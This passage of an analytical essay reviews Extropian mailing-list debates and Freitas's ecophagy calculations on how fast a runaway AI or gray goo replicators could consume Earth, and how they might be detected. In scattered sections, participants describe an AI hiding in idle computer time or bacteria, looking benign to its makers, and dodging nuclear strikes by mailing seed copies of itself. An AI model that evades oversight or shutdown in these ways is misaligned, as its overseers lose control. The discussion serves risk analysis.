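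Leitl disputed the density much more sharply. Bradbury had fitted 100,000 brains into a cubic centimetre, whereas Leitl thought one human equivalent would take up as much space as a small orange or a glass of water. If that means about 200 cubic centimetres, a 1-km asteroid would still have room for 2.6 trillion minds, some 300 times the number of people now alive. The two estimates differ by a factor of 20 million, but under either one, machines could find plenty of room for computation without killing anything.

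The journey was also plausible. Fifteen months earlier, NASA had landed a spacecraft on Eros, a near-Earth asteroid with about three times the mass of all life on Earth. Eros is stony, so machines made mainly of carbon would do better on a darker, carbon-rich asteroid. The spacecraft took four years to reach Eros, though some other asteroids are easier to reach. Space is therefore a poor refuge for an AI that expects its enemies to shut it down this week, unless it can hide on Earth in the meantime.

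Leitl agreed on the destination but not the timetable. He wrote that going into space was "absolutely required" because a planet's surface limits growth. He too expected small rocks to be used first and the Moon soon afterwards, since their material is easy to reach. He added that it would "not take many years to dim the Sun".

That remark makes Bradbury's plan much less reassuring. Machines that leave Earth alone and surround the Sun with collectors will freeze the biosphere unless they let some light through. They wouldn't need a planet's worth of material. The whole asteroid belt, spread as a film over a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit, would weigh less than 9 grams per square metre, about a tenth as much as office paper. Doing this in "not many years" would require fast growth. A 1,000-tonne factory that doubled once a year would take 51 years to match the belt's mass. To match it in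 five years, the factory would have to double about every five weeks. Leaving Earth first would delay the danger to living things, possibly for decades, but wouldn't remove it.

A superintelligence might leave Earth alone because Earth has little to offer it. Bradbury had made that case in July 1999, after another member, den Otter, worried that an AI might use "our atoms for something more useful", as paul@i2.to (1999) quoted him. When someone asked why a superintelligence would waste unique structures such as people for raw material, Leitl replied that the atoms of a human body could produce far more diversity, far faster, if properly rearranged. Bradbury (1999) accepted the point about atoms but doubted that a superintelligence would have a motive to rearrange them. He estimated that taking apart one planet to catch all the Sun's light would multiply the available power by 10^13, and that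 nanotechnology would make computing 10^8 times as dense. Taking apart most of the other planets might then add only a factor of three or four. He thought that after a gain of 10^21, converting people would hardly be worth considering.

He suspected that Earth was more likely to be removed for blocking a laser beam between two parts of the giant computer. Even then, the machines could bounce the beam around it, and he thought nostalgia for Earth would outweigh the trouble. He wouldn't promise this, because much would depend on how much of the mind running the system derived from uploaded humans and how much from AI that had evolved by itself. In a letter to National Public Radio the following March, Bradbury argued that one solar system had enough matter and energy for many "species" to evolve and live side by side.

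### Detection and the off switch

Bradbury's argument in the 2002 thread relied on human behavior as well as physics. He imagined an AI that had filled every computer it could reach and was losing capacity as humans unplugged them. To survive, it would have to add capacity faster than they removed it. He said he would resist such an AI himself unless he could see that its growth was in his interest, and that humans are amazingly ready to sacrifice themselves for their tribe.

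Corbin thought this described a project that had gone wrong in an obvious way, and that the AI would more probably have its makers' full cooperation from the beginning. They would be pleased with it as long as they believed it was behaving, and before long they wouldn't be able to affect it much, whatever they believed.

Bradbury then gave his main reason for doubting a sudden takeoff. A very powerful AI has to be compact, because signals can't travel faster than light. A compact AI uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, and people can detect both. He cited Freitas's ecophagy paper in support. He allowed only two ways for an AI to hide, by living inside all the planet's bacteria or by using 1 per cent of the time on every computer.

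The argument works better against gray goo than against a computer. A sudden rise in a meadow's temperature would have no innocent explanation, but the owners of a building full of processors expect it to run hot. An inspector could infer from the heat that a large computation was running, but not whether it was dangerous, so Corbin's contented makers could monitor the heat constantly and see nothing wrong.

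People who detected a runaway AI would still have to decide how to respond. Bradbury asked, as an aside, whether "only 4000 nuclear weapons" in American and Russian hands would be enough to sterilise one, and added that his mind didn't want to go there. (The day before, President Bush had announced an agreement to cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to 2,200 or fewer.) Such a defence could do much of the damage it was meant to prevent. Corbin also suggested that an AI could evade hydrogen bombs by sending starter pieces of itself around the world by parcel post, waiting a day, and then grabbing the whole crust at once. The parcels would probably take longer than a day to arrive, but the plan has the same two stages as Kurzweil's attack and would be just as hard to notice in time.

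Bradbury's appeal to human opposition depends on slow physical growth, so it isn't a separate argument for a long delay. People could use the off switch only if they had time to notice the growth, agree on what it was and act. They would have that time if the machines doubled every year, but not if they doubled every 100 seconds. Corbin and Leitl disputed that growth would be slow.

### Breeding machines or a single ruler

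Corbin hoped that builders would give AI a lasting incentive to be "reasonably nice" to humans, and he wished Yudkowsky well in his work on friendly AI. When pressed, he said that "nice" included things most people wouldn't consider nice, such as uploading people by force and transmitting them into exile from Earth. Under that policy, every human might survive while the AI consumed the whole biosphere.

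Leitl thought niceness of any kind was too weak a safeguard. Most of the ways a mind might develop are unfriendly to people, so the designers' constraints could have no gaps. The constraints would also have to "slay Darwin", ending natural selection permanently. He expected a population of AIs rather than a single one, with neighbours perhaps a centimetre apart, all breeding and diverging fast enough to watch. He complained that people kept inventing strange motives for such beings when "making babies" was enough. The machines that turned the most matter into offspring would become the most numerous, whatever their ancestors had wanted.

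He therefore called a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival could challenge, "unphysical". He thought most attempts to build one would produce something inert. Nearly all the rest would explode into a Blight, his term for a runaway plague of machines, named after the malevolent superintelligence in a Vinge novel. A few might become stable, but they would stagnate.

Competition would put Earth at greater risk, because it would undermine Bradbury's argument from diminishing returns. A mind without rivals can ignore a three- or fourfold gain in resources, but a lineage with rivals may be replaced by one that has four times as much. And if one lineage spared Earth out of nostalgia, another could still use its material.

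But Leitl mostly assumed, rather than argued, that the minds would breed. The assumption fit his view, which he had shared with the list earlier (Leitl 1999), that AI would arise from artificial evolution and that AI written by humans would "never become relevant". Minds that evolved through a long competition to reproduce might well go on reproducing, but a designed mind wouldn't have to.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who joined the thread on 15 May, asked why a singleton must reproduce and why its offspring must compete with one another. He pointed out that the Blight in Vinge's novel is either a singleton or a harmonious family. He thought four outcomes were possible: one superintelligence that never reproduces because it fears disloyal offspring, several that are friendly to one another, violent competition, and competition without violence because defence is easier than attack. He had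 seen no convincing argument that any of them was more likely than the others.

Physics doesn't force copies to diverge, either. Natural selection needs heritable differences, and a machine can check its blueprint before it builds. Suppose each new nanomachine tests its instructions against a 128-bit checksum and shuts down if they don't match. A randomly altered blueprint would pass with a probability of about 3 × 10^-39. Converting the entire biosphere into the 70-million-atom machines described by Freitas would take about 6 × 10^32 copies. Even if every copy contained an error, the chance that any got through would be about two in a million. Damage to the checking mechanism would raise the risk, and the check wouldn't stop a mind from deliberately rewriting itself. That is the serious part of Leitl's worry, and it depends on what such minds want, which evolution alone doesn't determine.

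Bradbury and Dai then discussed the scale of stars, where the arguments tended to favour whoever arrived first. Bradbury observed that a Matrioshka brain can't easily reproduce, because it must wait until it drifts near enough material for a second one. He also thought it futile to attack a civilisation with mature nanotechnology and time to prepare. If people spread through the solar system early and set up courts that everyone respected, he saw no reason for physical competition. Samantha Atkins thought even this was too gloomy. She asked why beings with such abundance would live in permanent fear of each other or still need property rights, which she called a nineteenth-century idea.

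The defence Bradbury described could protect Earth only if somebody on Earth had the nanotechnology and wanted to use it that way. Courts would protect the biosphere only if they recognised somebody's claim to keep it.

The last dispute was over the resources needed to keep order. Yudkowsky had described a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would control the underlying hardware and stop its users from harming one another. When Leitl asked him to estimate the resources this would take, Yudkowsky told him to produce his own numbers. On 20 May Leitl gave a rough estimate, writing that he didn't see how a Sysop could use much less than 90 per cent of all resources. A mature civilisation uses "every single atom", he wrote, so policing would
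take resources away from other uses. He argued that every agent would need its own, cleverer warden, and that each warden would have to simulate the surrounding world to see where the agent's acts might lead.

Leitl gave no calculation for the 90 per cent. It would follow if each warden needed nine times the resources of the agent it watched, but he gave no reason to choose nine over two or a tenth. Even if policing took that much, a singleton would still be possible, since a ruler with no rivals could use resources wastefully and keep control. His starting assumption, that no atom is ever spare, already implies that Earth will be used up. Protecting one planet is also a much smaller job than the one he estimated, because a guard would have to stop machines from landing or blocking the sunlight but wouldn't need to monitor the thoughts of every mind in the solar system.

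## Machines that feed on living matter: Freitas's calculation

Two years before Leitl told the Extropians that machines could transform Earth's surface in a few days, Freitas worked out what would slow such machines down. His paper came out in April 2000, the same month as Joy's essay. Bradbury, who commented on drafts, recalled that Freitas pressed the Foresight Institute not to answer Joy until there were numbers to argue about. Freitas thought machines able to consume every kind of living matter were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take a long, deliberate effort. He asked how fast they could work if somebody built them.

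### Copying, spreading and scarce elements

If only copying speed mattered, the machines' mass would grow as M = M₀ × e^(t/τ), where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the time a machine takes to build a copy. Freitas started with one machine of 1.7 × 10^-18 kg and stopped at 1.2 × 10^15 kg, the most he thought the carbon in living things could supply. Growing by that factor, about 7 × 10^32, takes 76 copying times. The biosphere would therefore last 76 seconds if each copy took one second, or a little over two hours if each took 100 seconds.

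The 100 seconds comes from Drexler's design for a molecular arm, which has 4 million atoms and performs about a million operations a second. A machine with two such arms and a simple computer would need at least 70 million atoms, so it would take a minute or two to build another. To copy itself in one second, it would have to move its arms about a hundred times as fast. They would become very hot, and the heat would shake the parts and cause mistakes. Freitas gives the example of a tiny force sensor that misreads 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature (300 K) but 16 per cent at 1,000 K. He called a one-second copying time "probably unachievable", so the 76 seconds is not a forecast. Drexler's estimate for a more versatile molecular factory was 1,000 seconds, which would increase the two hours to 21 hours.

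The machines would also need time to spread across the Earth. Freitas's formula for this time is √(4πR²/N)/v, where R is Earth's radius, v is the machines' speed and N is the number of places they start from. At the wind's speed of 10 metres a second, machines from a single site need about a month. A hundred evenly spaced sites cut this to three days, and a million cut it to 40 minutes. For spreading to take no longer than the two hours of copying, the machines would have to start from some 90,000 sites.

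Shortages of particular elements could also slow copying. The nanomachine designs Freitas examined are 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2 per cent for the human body and 0.05 per cent for crustal rock. A machine that had to collect its sulphur from living matter might take 19 to 41 times as long to copy itself. At 41 times, the two-hour copying time would become about three and a half days. Nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine could also run short, though Freitas expected designers to avoid most such problems by choosing other materials. Presumably they could reduce the need for sulphur too, so this limit applies only to particular designs.

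Replication would be easier for a machine with a narrow diet. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that feed on something uniform and rich in energy, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. The world's road asphalt weighs about 0.6 per cent as much as his figure for all living things, so such an outbreak would ruin the roads but use up little of the biosphere.

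Burning all living matter would use about 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the air, so oxygen would not run out. The machines would not need sunlight at first either, because the living matter on a typical square metre of land holds about 10^8 joules of usable energy, as much as ten days of strong sun.

To consume the whole biosphere, the machines would also have to eat faster than plants grow back. Freitas estimated that this would mean removing between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biosphere each year. The modern census of living carbon would raise the upper figure to nearly 20 per cent, because the same yearly growth would be a larger share of a smaller stock.

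### The heat balance

None of these limits rules out conversion within a day. Freitas found that waste heat restricts the machines much more. Following Drexler, he assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules (100 MJ), roughly the energy in three litres of petrol, if the designers made no special effort to save energy. He then asked how quickly machines could convert the biosphere without raising Earth's mean surface temperature above some chosen value. His answer was

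t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here t is the time in seconds and E is the heat the machines release, in joules. T is the chosen temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The first term in the brackets is the heat the whole planet radiates to space each second at that temperature. This is Earth's surface area, 4πR², or 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, multiplied by the heat each square metre radiates, εσT⁴. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's heat that the surface emits, and Freitas used 0.97. P is the sunlight that heats the planet, which he put at 1.75 × 10^17 watts. Earth must also radiate that heat, so the machines can release only the difference between the two terms.

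With no machines, the two terms are equal at 281 K, or 8°C. Earth's real average is about 15°C. Freitas counted all the sunlight that strikes Earth, although the planet reflects about 30 per cent of it, and he left out the greenhouse effect. These simplifications have opposite effects on the temperature and nearly cancel.

Freitas's headline figure of about 20 months assumes that the planet is allowed to warm by 4°C, to 285 K. He thought climatologists would notice a change of about that size at once. At 285 K Earth radiates 1.85 × 10^17 watts, which leaves 1.0 × 10^16 watts for the machines, about 500 times the power humanity now uses. Building 5 × 10^15 kg of machines at 100 MJ per kilogram releases 5 × 10^23 joules. Dividing the heat by the power gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months.

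That power comes to about 20 watts for each square metre of Earth. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds only about 4 watts per square metre, yet climate scientists expect it to warm the planet by about 3°C eventually, partly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. To keep warming within 4°C permanently, the machines would have to work more slowly than the formula allows. Freitas recognised that greenhouse gases would amplify the warming, and he treated this as an advantage for the defenders.

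The result depends more on the mass of the machines. For this calculation, Freitas assumed that the finished machines would weigh as much as all living things, but elsewhere in the paper he capped their mass at 1.2 × 10^15 kg, because machines made mainly of carbon would run out of carbon at that point. With that cap, the time falls from 20 months to less than five. If the machines weigh only as much as the living carbon counted in the modern census, 5.5 × 10^14 kg, they could finish in about two months without exceeding 4°C of warming.

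Freitas also worked through a case in which the planet warms to 300 K, or 27°C, and each machine can copy itself in 100 seconds. Heat doesn't limit the machines at first. A single machine's descendants double about 95 times in roughly two hours and reach 5 × 10^10 kg, a hundred-thousandth of his figure for the biosphere. By then they are releasing 5 × 10^16 watts, all the planet can shed at 300 K, and they would need about 17 more doublings to match the mass of the biosphere.

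From that point the machines' total power can't rise. Each doubling builds twice as much as the one before it with the same power, so it takes twice as long. Freitas put the total time for the 17 doublings at about 7 months. The first takes only a few minutes, and the last takes about half the total.

Freitas seems to have counted some of the heat twice in his 7-month estimate. His value for E covers the whole biosphere, although the last doubling builds only half the machines. Dividing E by the available power already gives the time for all 17 doublings, which is just under four months at 300 K. Freitas treated this as the time for the last doubling alone and multiplied it by two to include the others, which made his estimate about twice as long as it should be. He didn't do this in the 4°C case, so his 20-month estimate is consistent with his assumptions.

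### Conversion in three days

The same formula can test Leitl's "few days". The table uses Freitas's figure of 5 × 10^15 kg. The middle columns show how long conversion takes if the mean surface temperature may not exceed 285, 300 or 373 K (the boiling point of water). The last column shows the temperature if the machines finish in three days and release their heat evenly.

| Heat per kilogram built | Time at 285 K | Time at 300 K | Time at 373 K | Temperature if done in three days |
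|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 19 months | 3.7 months | 16 days | 520 K (about 250°C) |
| 10 MJ | 58 days | 11 days | 38 hours | 340 K (65°C) |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 27 hours | 4 hours | 289 K (15°C) |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 2.7 hours | 23 minutes | 282 K (9°C) |

At 1 MJ per kilogram, the planet warms by only 7 or 8 degrees above the 281 K that the formula gives without machines. Global heat would therefore not prevent the machines from consuming the biosphere in a few days, but they would have to be a hundred times as efficient as Freitas thought likely.

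The machines in the top row couldn't heat the planet to 520 K, because they couldn't get enough energy. Freitas calculated that burning every living thing would release about 10^23 joules. All the sunlight that strikes Earth in three days would add less than half that amount. Together they supply under a third of the 5 × 10^23 joules that the machines need, so machines this inefficient couldn't finish in three days at any temperature.

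The machines could still burn whatever fuel there was. The living matter and soil carbon that Leitl relied on hold roughly 7 × 10^22 joules by modern figures. If the machines released all that energy within three days, the formula gives a mean surface temperature of about 355 K, or 82°C.

The formula applies to a planet that has settled at its new temperature, which would take longer than three days. Freitas calculated that burning the whole biosphere would warm the oceans and upper crust by only a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly. But the machines would release the heat where living things are, mostly on land, under a layer of air that conducts heat badly. If the heat stayed in the machines and the biomass they consumed, it would be enough to raise their temperature by about 5,000 degrees. A three-day conversion would therefore make the land much hotter than the planet's average,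 while the deep sea would hardly warm.

Too much heat makes living matter harder for the machines to use. Above 373 K the water in living tissue boils away, and the machines can no longer use reactions that take place in solution. Sugar caramelises at 433 K, and wood and paper can catch fire at about 500 K. The machines themselves might withstand more heat, since diamond doesn't burn in air until about 870 K. Freitas therefore concluded that conversion might have to stop before it was complete.

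Heat limits how fast machines could turn living matter into more machines, but it doesn't set a minimum time for killing most of what lives on land. Trees and mammals die well below the boiling point of water, and a forest could burn before the machines consumed it. Microbes deep underground would survive, as would many sea creatures, at least until the loss of all land plants affected them.

In May 2000, Peter McCluskey suggested on another mailing list that a replicator might need only a tenth of the living matter around it to make copies, and could break up the rest and leave it for later. By his estimate, destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's heat limit suggests, with the same result for anyone living on the planet. He argued that the calculation should start from the least energy needed to disable living things, which Freitas had not estimated.

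### Finney's objections

Hal Finney (2000) made the first detailed criticism in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to the Extropians list on 13 May. Finney, a programmer who had worked on the encryption software PGP, praised Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but thought the numbers didn't support the paper's reassuring conclusion.

The 20-month figure assumes that the machines limit their heat to avoid being noticed. Finney called this absurd. He imagined people noticing that New York had disappeared, then deciding that it couldn't have because the global temperature had risen by no more than four degrees. Machines that eat the whole biosphere can't stay hidden until the end, so they have no reason to work slowly throughout. Bradbury agreed that the scenario made little sense as a story, but replied that the paper was meant only to set limits. However,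 20 months is how long the machines would take if they chose to keep the planet cool, not a limit on how fast they can work.

Finney also objected to the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Machines meant to avoid notice would be designed to waste as little energy as possible, whereas Drexler's estimate was for designs in which saving energy was not a priority. Finney pointed out that the paper gave 38 MJ per kilogram for plants, so Freitas was assuming that nanotechnology would be less energy-efficient than plants. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the 7 months would fall to about three weeks.

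The comparison with plants is weaker than it looks. Freitas's 38 MJ is the energy input per kilogram of carbon that plants fix. Dry wood is about half carbon and stores 19 MJ per kilogram, or 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. The figure therefore seems to measure the energy that plants store, not the heat they lose, and most plants waste far more sunlight than they store.

Bacteria are a better comparison, and they support Finney's figure. When they grow on sugar in air, they release roughly 10 to 15 MJ of heat per kilogram (dry weight) of new cells, and the fastest double in about 20 minutes. Bradbury answered that early nanotechnology would certainly be less efficient than life, which has had billions of years to improve, and that he knew of no evidence a machine could be both efficient and fast. Bacteria are both by most standards, though they are at least ten times slower than Freitas's 100-second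 machine. So 10 MJ per kilogram is a reasonable guess for a machine about as efficient as a microbe, and the three-week estimate deserves at least as much attention as the 20-month one.

Finney's most alarming estimate was too short. He wrote that if machines reached Drexler's theoretical best of 0.1 MJ per kilogram, everything would be over "in minutes", perhaps in as little as 76 seconds. In Freitas's own table, the last doubling at that efficiency takes about 1,000 seconds if the planet may heat to the boiling point of water, but about 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, at 300 K. The 76-second figure also depends on a one-second copying time, which Freitas thought unachievable.

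Even so, heat would hardly slow machines of that kind. Freitas estimated that warming wet living matter by one degree takes about 3,200 joules per kilogram, so 0.1 MJ per kilogram would warm it by about 30 degrees even if none of the heat escaped. The time needed would then depend on copying speed and distance. Starting from a single machine that copies itself every 100 seconds, conversion would take at least two hours by the simple growth formula, and in practice weeks because of the distance. The case for a long delay therefore depends on the machines being wasteful. Bradbury's doubt about combining speed with very high efficiency is more convincing, since 0.1 MJ per kilogram is about a hundred times better than bacteria manage, and he observed that nobody had shown a concrete way to achieve it.

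In a follow-up message, Finney calculated that once the machines used enough power to warm the planet by 4°C, six or seven more doublings would give them enough to boil water everywhere. At 100 seconds per doubling, that would take about ten minutes. He had rounded his figures, and the exact formula gives only about five doublings. Finney argued that the machines would kill everything long before they had finished converting it.

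Freitas was right about the power, but the temperature would take longer to rise. Warming the whole atmosphere by one degree takes 5 × 10^21 joules. At the power that would eventually warm Earth by 4°C, the air alone would need more than three weeks to warm that much. Heating all of it to the boiling point of water at the higher power would take about two weeks, although places close to the machines would become lethal far sooner.

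This delay weakens Freitas's argument more than Finney's. If the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds, the global temperature will barely have risen by the time they have enough power to boil the oceans' surface. Anyone who waited for an anomaly in the climate record would be weeks too late. An early warning would have to come from local hot spots.

### Seeing them in time

Freitas proposed using geostationary satellites, which stay above one place on Earth, to watch the whole surface continuously in infrared light for hot spots. Over the long term he also wanted direct sampling of land, sea and air, and a research programme to develop defences. He argued that fast machines would be hot and therefore easy to see, while slow ones would leave years in which to find them, so defenders who had prepared could act in time. He expected the defence to add little heat, because breaking a complex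 machine takes much less energy than building one.

Machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds, using 100 MJ per kilogram, would give off one megawatt per kilogram. A hundred kilograms of them would be about as bright as a 100-megawatt wildfire, which is roughly the size that existing geostationary weather satellites can detect.

The warning time depends on how fast the machines double. Regardless of their efficiency, machines surrounded by food would need about 29 more doublings to go from 100 megawatts to 5 × 10^16 watts, the most that Earth can shed at 300 K. That would take 48 minutes at 100 seconds per doubling, eight hours at 1,000 seconds, and a month at one day. A satellite a thousand times as sensitive would add ten doublings of warning, but in the fastest case that is only 17 minutes. Finney made the same objection more roughly when he wrote that better sensors would catch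 the machines only minutes or an hour earlier.

An outbreak at a single site would give defenders more time, because the machines would have to spread. Bradbury mainly had this kind of outbreak in mind when he suggested satellites that would observe each place every few hours to few days. That is too seldom, because machines moving at 10 metres a second could travel 216 km in every direction in six hours and cover an area about the size of Bangladesh. He also proposed a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments to test air and water for by-products such as nitrogen oxides. He expected growth to be patchy and the patches to stand out, because deserts, ice and open ocean hold so little living matter. Finney replied that defenders might be able to destroy a few dozen or a few hundred hot spots, but not millions.

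Bradbury admitted that when he first read the paper, he was shocked by how short 20 months was and thought everyone was doomed. He changed his mind after considering that defenders with stockpiled weapons could deploy them in days to weeks, so it would hardly matter whether they had 7 months or 20. His answer is reasonable for those two cases, but it fails when the warning lasts 48 minutes and is doubtful when the whole conversion takes three weeks.

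### Whether anyone could stop them

Finney's other main complaint was that Freitas wrote as though detecting the machines were the hard part. McCluskey agreed, citing AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as dangers that people often detect early but still fail to contain.

The most ambitious defence in Freitas's paper would use about 10^21 microscopic machines to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Finney called this one of the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and wrote that gray goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" by the time anyone could build it. Freitas had assumed that the defenders' machines could safely enter any living cell, but that the attackers' machines were too primitive to save energy.

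Bradbury replied that defence would begin with simple heat and gas monitoring and improve along with the threat. He said the paper tacitly assumed that both sides would have comparable technology. But comparable technology isn't enough for a defender who has to cover the whole planet before the first attack, because the attacker needs just one working design and can choose when to release it. Yudkowsky sided with Finney, adding that even if Freitas was right in every detail, that wouldn't mean there was a safe path to nanotechnology, because nations might first use it to make better fighter jets and large numbers of nuclear weapons.

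Bradbury also suggested defences that would need less advanced technology. When Leitl objected that a worldwide network of sensors and rapid-response machines would be hard to build and slow to get working, Bradbury answered that defenders could simply incinerate infected regions. In another message he suggested lines of radioactive waste to stop machines crossing the ground, and wrote that "as a last resort you simply nuke em". Survivors in bunkers or in space could rebuild afterwards. A few such fires might be worth it to save everything else, but using them against thousands of outbreaks would destroy much of the biosphere they were supposed to protect.

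In a late 2000 reply to Freitas, which Freitas and Merkle quote, Joy wrote that a nanotechnological shield appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". He had already warned that such a shield could attack the biosphere by mistake. The cell-inspecting version shows why, since it would put machines programmed to destroy intruders inside every large organism on Earth. Freitas preferred defensive machines that couldn't copy themselves. That would limit the damage from a fault, but 10^21 machines could still malfunction in the same way at once.

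Freitas and Merkle answered in 2004 that trying to block the research would be even more dangerous. They expected any ban on the whole field to fail, and thought it would slow responsible groups more than others, leaving the world without defences against attackers. They wanted to ban the most dangerous machines and apply lighter rules to the rest. They compared the emergency response to how a city fights fires, with equipment ranging from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of air tankers. They also quoted Joy's remark in late 2003 that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start".

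The fire comparison is an odd choice. McCluskey had used wildfires to make the opposite point, since large ones often burn for weeks after everybody knows about them. The argument against a general ban, even if right, shows only that having no defence would be dangerous. It doesn't show that the shield would be safe, which is what Joy doubted.

Freitas also proposed an international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves outdoors, while allowing research on safer manufacturing systems to continue. The moratorium avoids Joy's objection because it puts no machines into anybody's cells, and it doesn't require 48 minutes' warning. But it would work only if everyone obeyed it or inspectors found those who didn't.

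Eight years later, little of the planned defence had appeared. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced a fund for protection against nanoweapons, but a spokesman said it would not pay for orbiting laser platforms in the near future. Its first goal was a much cheaper study, for which Freitas requested $30,000 in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*. His calculations suggested that machines could place carbon atoms very reliably at about 80 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, some atoms might bond in the wrong places, and a microscopic machine would have no room for spare production lines to make up for such mistakes. If so, a refrigerated factory could still build things out of diamond, but a diamond replicator loose in a forest would make too many errors to finish copying itself.

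## Replicators that live on air, rock and sunlight, and whether any could be built

Machines that eat living matter have to slow down because burning it releases heat that the planet must shed. Machines that run on sunlight mostly avoid this limit, since the energy they release was reaching Earth anyway. Freitas worked through three cases in which machines grow on air, rock or the seabed. In these cases, living things would lose their light or face a huge population of machines that had multiplied elsewhere.

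### Gray dust

The first case, gray dust, is an airborne machine that builds copies of itself from carbon dioxide, nitrogen, oxygen and water vapour. Freitas thought it would be very difficult, but possible in theory, to make a replicator almost entirely from the four elements in those gases: carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Of three published nanomachine parts he checked, one is 91 per cent these elements by weight. The other two are less than 40 per cent, mainly because they contain so much silicon.

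Smaller machines copy themselves faster because they have more surface for each gram they must build. But ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, and a very small machine can't survive much damage. Freitas's design therefore has a graphite shield 215 nanometres thick around a core 59 nanometres in radius. The whole machine is about as big as a small bacterium, and he put its copying time at 2,750 seconds, or 46 minutes.

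At that rate, the descendants of one machine would block 1 per cent of the world's sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days. He took 1 per cent as the smallest dimming that instruments would reliably detect, so there would be about 3.5 hours to respond. The machines would weigh about 370 million tonnes, which is roughly as much as all the people now alive and less than a thousandth of the mass he assumed for machines that eat the whole biosphere.

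While the machines are few, each new one catches light that no other machine was using, so the energy for building increases with the population and growth is exponential. Once their shadows cover the planet, a new machine can only take light from the others, and exponential growth ends. Freitas called this the "opacity brake". From then on, sunlight limits production to about 140,000 tonnes a second.

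His copying time looks too short, and one of his two reasons for it contains a mistake. He calculated that a machine 1 micron in radius would need 12,300 seconds to collect its carbon, because carbon dioxide is so scarce in air. His formula, with his own inputs, gives 12 seconds. He seems to have entered the volume of a mole of gas in litres where the formula needs cubic metres. Sunlight is a much tighter limit than carbon. By his other formula, the shielded machine would need an hour of strong noon light to gather the energy for one copy, or about four hours at the average brightness over day and night. Assembly would also be slow, because the shield makes the machine a hundred times as heavy as the bare one that he expected to copy itself in 100 seconds. Arms of the same speed would need nearly three hours. At three or four hours per copy, the sky would darken in 8 to 10 days, and the last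 hundredfold increase would take 14 to 18 hours.

Both his estimate and this longer one leave out travel time. According to Freitas's table, machines drifting on the wind from a single site need about a month to spread around the world. It may take longer, since gases released in one hemisphere take about a year to mix thoroughly into the other. For travel to take only two days, somebody would have to release the machines at about 170 evenly spaced sites.

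"All sunlight" is also an approximation. Freitas meant that the machines' shadows would cover the Earth if none overlapped. If the machines were scattered at random, some shadows would overlap, and about 37 per cent of the light would still pass between them. But the machines would keep adding the same mass again in every copying time, and once there were five times as many, less than 1 per cent of the light would get through.

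Darkness alone might not destroy the biosphere. After an asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago, soot and dust probably stopped most photosynthesis for months or longer. About three quarters of all species died out, but seeds, spores and deep-sea creatures survived, and forests grew back when the sky cleared. Gray dust, however, would replace itself faster than rain could wash it out. It would also keep removing carbon dioxide from the air until plants had neither light nor carbon. Freitas calculated that the dust would use up all the carbon in the air in another 72 days, based on a figure of 520 billion tonnes. The air now holds about 900 billion tonnes, so four months is closer.

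Freitas expected defenders to catch up once the brake took effect. He proposed launching 88 kg of non-replicating machines from each of a million sites. They would carry a fine net down through the atmosphere, clearing the air in about 24 hours. But each carrier needs about 400 watts of visible sunlight per square metre to pull its piece of net, and sunlight is that strong only around noon on a bright day. It would lose power at night, or as soon as it sank into the dust it was meant to collect.

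Finding the dust earlier would help more. Monitors in chip factories could already count ten particles in a cubic metre of air, and Freitas thought better ones might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of their final density. If the machines copied themselves every three or four hours, detecting them that early would add about two days of warning. But the monitors would have to distinguish a handful of machines from the 20 million specks in each cubic metre of quiet country air.

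### Rock and seabed

Gray lichens would grow on bare rock and consist mostly of elements common in rock, such as silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen. Sunlight would limit their growth too. Freitas assumed they would capture sunlight across all of Earth's land for eight hours a day and use 30 per cent of it. They would then take about 2.6 years to match his figure for the mass of life on land, and by then would have converted the top centimetre of the ground.

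The 2.6 years is less reassuring than it sounds, because machines that catch all that light must already lie above every leaf, leaving land plants in the dark from the first day. A layer one micron thick would be enough, and at Freitas's rate of production it would take less than two hours to build. Spreading from one small colony to the whole world is the slow part, and its speed depends on how the machines travel. A colony spreading one kilometre a day would need more than five years to go 2,000 km, and defenders could test the soil ahead of it.

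Gray plankton would grow on the seabed and later invade the land. By Freitas's figures, frozen methane deposits under the sea hold about 10 to 20 times as much carbon as all living things, but they offer very little energy without oxygen. Combining methane with dissolved carbon dioxide yields about 0.5 MJ per kilogram of carbon, whereas he assumed that building a kilogram of machinery takes 100 MJ. The machines would have to bring down at least 7 kg of oxygen from the surface for every kilogram they built. This makes gray plankton the least convincing of the three.

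If such machines did exist, they would be harder to find than he thought. He expected defenders to notice 20,000 tonnes of them because their heat, 0.005 watts per square metre, would warm the water above. In the same paper, he gives Earth's natural heat flow as 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times as much. Currents disperse that natural heat without leaving the temperature difference he proposed to measure, so they would disperse the machines' heat even more easily.

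### Smalley against Drexler

Nobody has built any of these machines. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between him and Drexler in December 2003. The introduction to *Drexler Smalley Debate* lists his two scientific objections, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers", and says he also feared that talk of danger would undermine public support for nanotechnology.

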